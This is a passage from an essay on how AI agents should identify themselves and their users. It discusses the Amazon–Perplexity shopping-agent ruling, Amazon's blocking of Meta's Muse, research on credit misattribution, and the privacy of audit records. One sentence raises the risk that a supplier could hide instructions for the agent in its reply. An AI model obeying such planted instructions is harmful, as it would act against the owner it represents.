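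The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the technical details that decided the case. The customer's browser requests the pages from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The federal law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access to a computer, and the judges read this to mean a person. They treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon. The digital-rights group EFF, which had advised the court, agreed because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

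Under this law, the customer visited the store, even if they feel that the agent did the shopping. The judges did not decide whether an agent has to announce itself. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left Amazon free to enforce its own terms of service. The result might be different if the AI company's servers contacted the store directly.

On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the Assistant out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach, relying on contract law in an amended complaint on September 21 and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The duty to identify an agent may therefore come to depend on each website's terms.

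The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a Meta assistant that Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that its access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This wording is awkward for customers, because they accepted the terms but the agent's maker decides whether it identifies itself.

Most agents seem to be undisclosed. Stojan cites the security company Arkose Labs, which found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classified as legitimate had no verified disclosure of the agent or whom it represented. Arkose relied on its own judgment of which sessions were legitimate, and some agents may have identified themselves in ways it could not verify. But if the figure is roughly right, a store that turned away every agent without a verified identity would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones.

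### Less overclaiming, perhaps more disowning

The psychological case for giving the agent a separate identity is mostly inference, because no experiment has yet compared the same messages sent under the user's name and under the agent's. The inference that a separate identity would reduce overclaiming is fairly strong. Among people who signed postcards that an AI had written, far more credited the AI when a menu listed it as a possible author than when they had to think of it themselves. In the memory experiment, people confused their own ideas with the chatbot's after a week, when they had few cues left to tell them apart. A different name on the agent's emails would give the user a lasting cue about who wrote them, and would make the agent visible as another possible cause of the messages.

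The students who built applications with coding agents had to credit the agent in their commits for their course, yet those who never declared any work by hand typically still claimed some of the code as their own. Correct labels did not eliminate these claims, and without a comparison group whose commits carried only the students' names, we can't tell whether the labels reduced them.

A label can also cause the opposite mistake, leading owners to credit the agent with their own decisions. In the memory experiment, people often credited their own idea to the chatbot if it had written the sentence. An owner who told the agent to offer a refund and later finds the offer under the agent's name might conclude that the agent decided to make it. Under cue integration, this is most likely when the owner only vaguely remembers the instruction and so relies more on the name.

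Better labels might avoid some of this by showing who wrote an email separately from who made the decision in it, much as Git separates the author from the person who signs off. The sent folder could show "written by the agent, refund approved by you on March 3", or "written by the agent, refund not in your instructions". The software could fill in the first label from a record of approvals. The second is much harder, because the software would have to recognise that the email contains a refund and compare that with a vague instruction.

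Separate identities should also make review easier, and this benefit depends very little on psychology. If the owner sent 200 messages last week and the agent sent 12, the owner could list the agent's 12 and read them in a few minutes. If the agent had used the owner's name, the owner would have to go through all 212 and recognise which were not theirs. It is uncertain whether the owner would also read the agent's messages more critically if they were labelled, because the code-review experiments with AI labels had conflicting results and none compared the agent's name with the reviewer's own.

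The owner may also treat the agent's messages as the agent's business and stop reading them. People took less credit for their own actions when the on-screen partner Bobby could have stepped in, even when they had clear information about who acted. This finding falls well short of showing that an owner would ignore a separate folder for the agent's mail, but such a folder would be easy to ignore.

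### What the agent's identity reveals about its user

Naming the agent can expose private facts about the person behind it. Flanagan points out that someone may use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or because they want to look for a new contract without their current clients finding out. The service might need to know only that the agent has permission, and she notes that it can check this without learning who gave the permission. Jones and colleagues likewise allow a token to represent the user by a pseudonym.

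A pseudonym protects less if it stays the same everywhere. Flanagan worries mainly that services could match an agent's identifiers and piece together one person's activities, much as advertisers track people across websites. Using a different identifier for each service would make this harder, but it would also make it harder to trace a mistake from one service to the next, which is what the audit records are for.

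Those records could reveal even more than the identifiers, because they describe what the user wanted. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing their whole instruction to an agent. The user might have asked for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

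Recipients may also treat an agent differently once they recognise it. Flanagan suggests that a service could offer agents more efficient ways to get information and make purchases. But a store that earns money from advertisements and upgrades has a reason to dislike customers who never see them, and Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Perplexity's reluctance to identify its agent makes sense, since a label would have made the agent easier to block. However, hiding an agent's identity doesn't guarantee that it will avoid being blocked, as Muse's users discovered.

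People may react too. Some of the postcard writers feared that recipients would be offended to learn the sender had not bothered to write. The supplier might take an agent's email as a sign that the owner didn't care about the dispute, or ignore it until a person wrote. A less scrupulous supplier could hide instructions for the agent in its reply. These reactions are plausible, but the evidence from Amazon concerns one company with its own commercial interests, and the postcard writers were only guessing how others would feel.

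The refund dispute shows why different people should see different parts of the record. Suppose the owner had allowed the agent to settle for up to $500. The mail service might need that limit to block any larger offer, and the owner would want to see it next to every message the agent sent. But if the supplier could see the limit, it would know to ask for the full $500.
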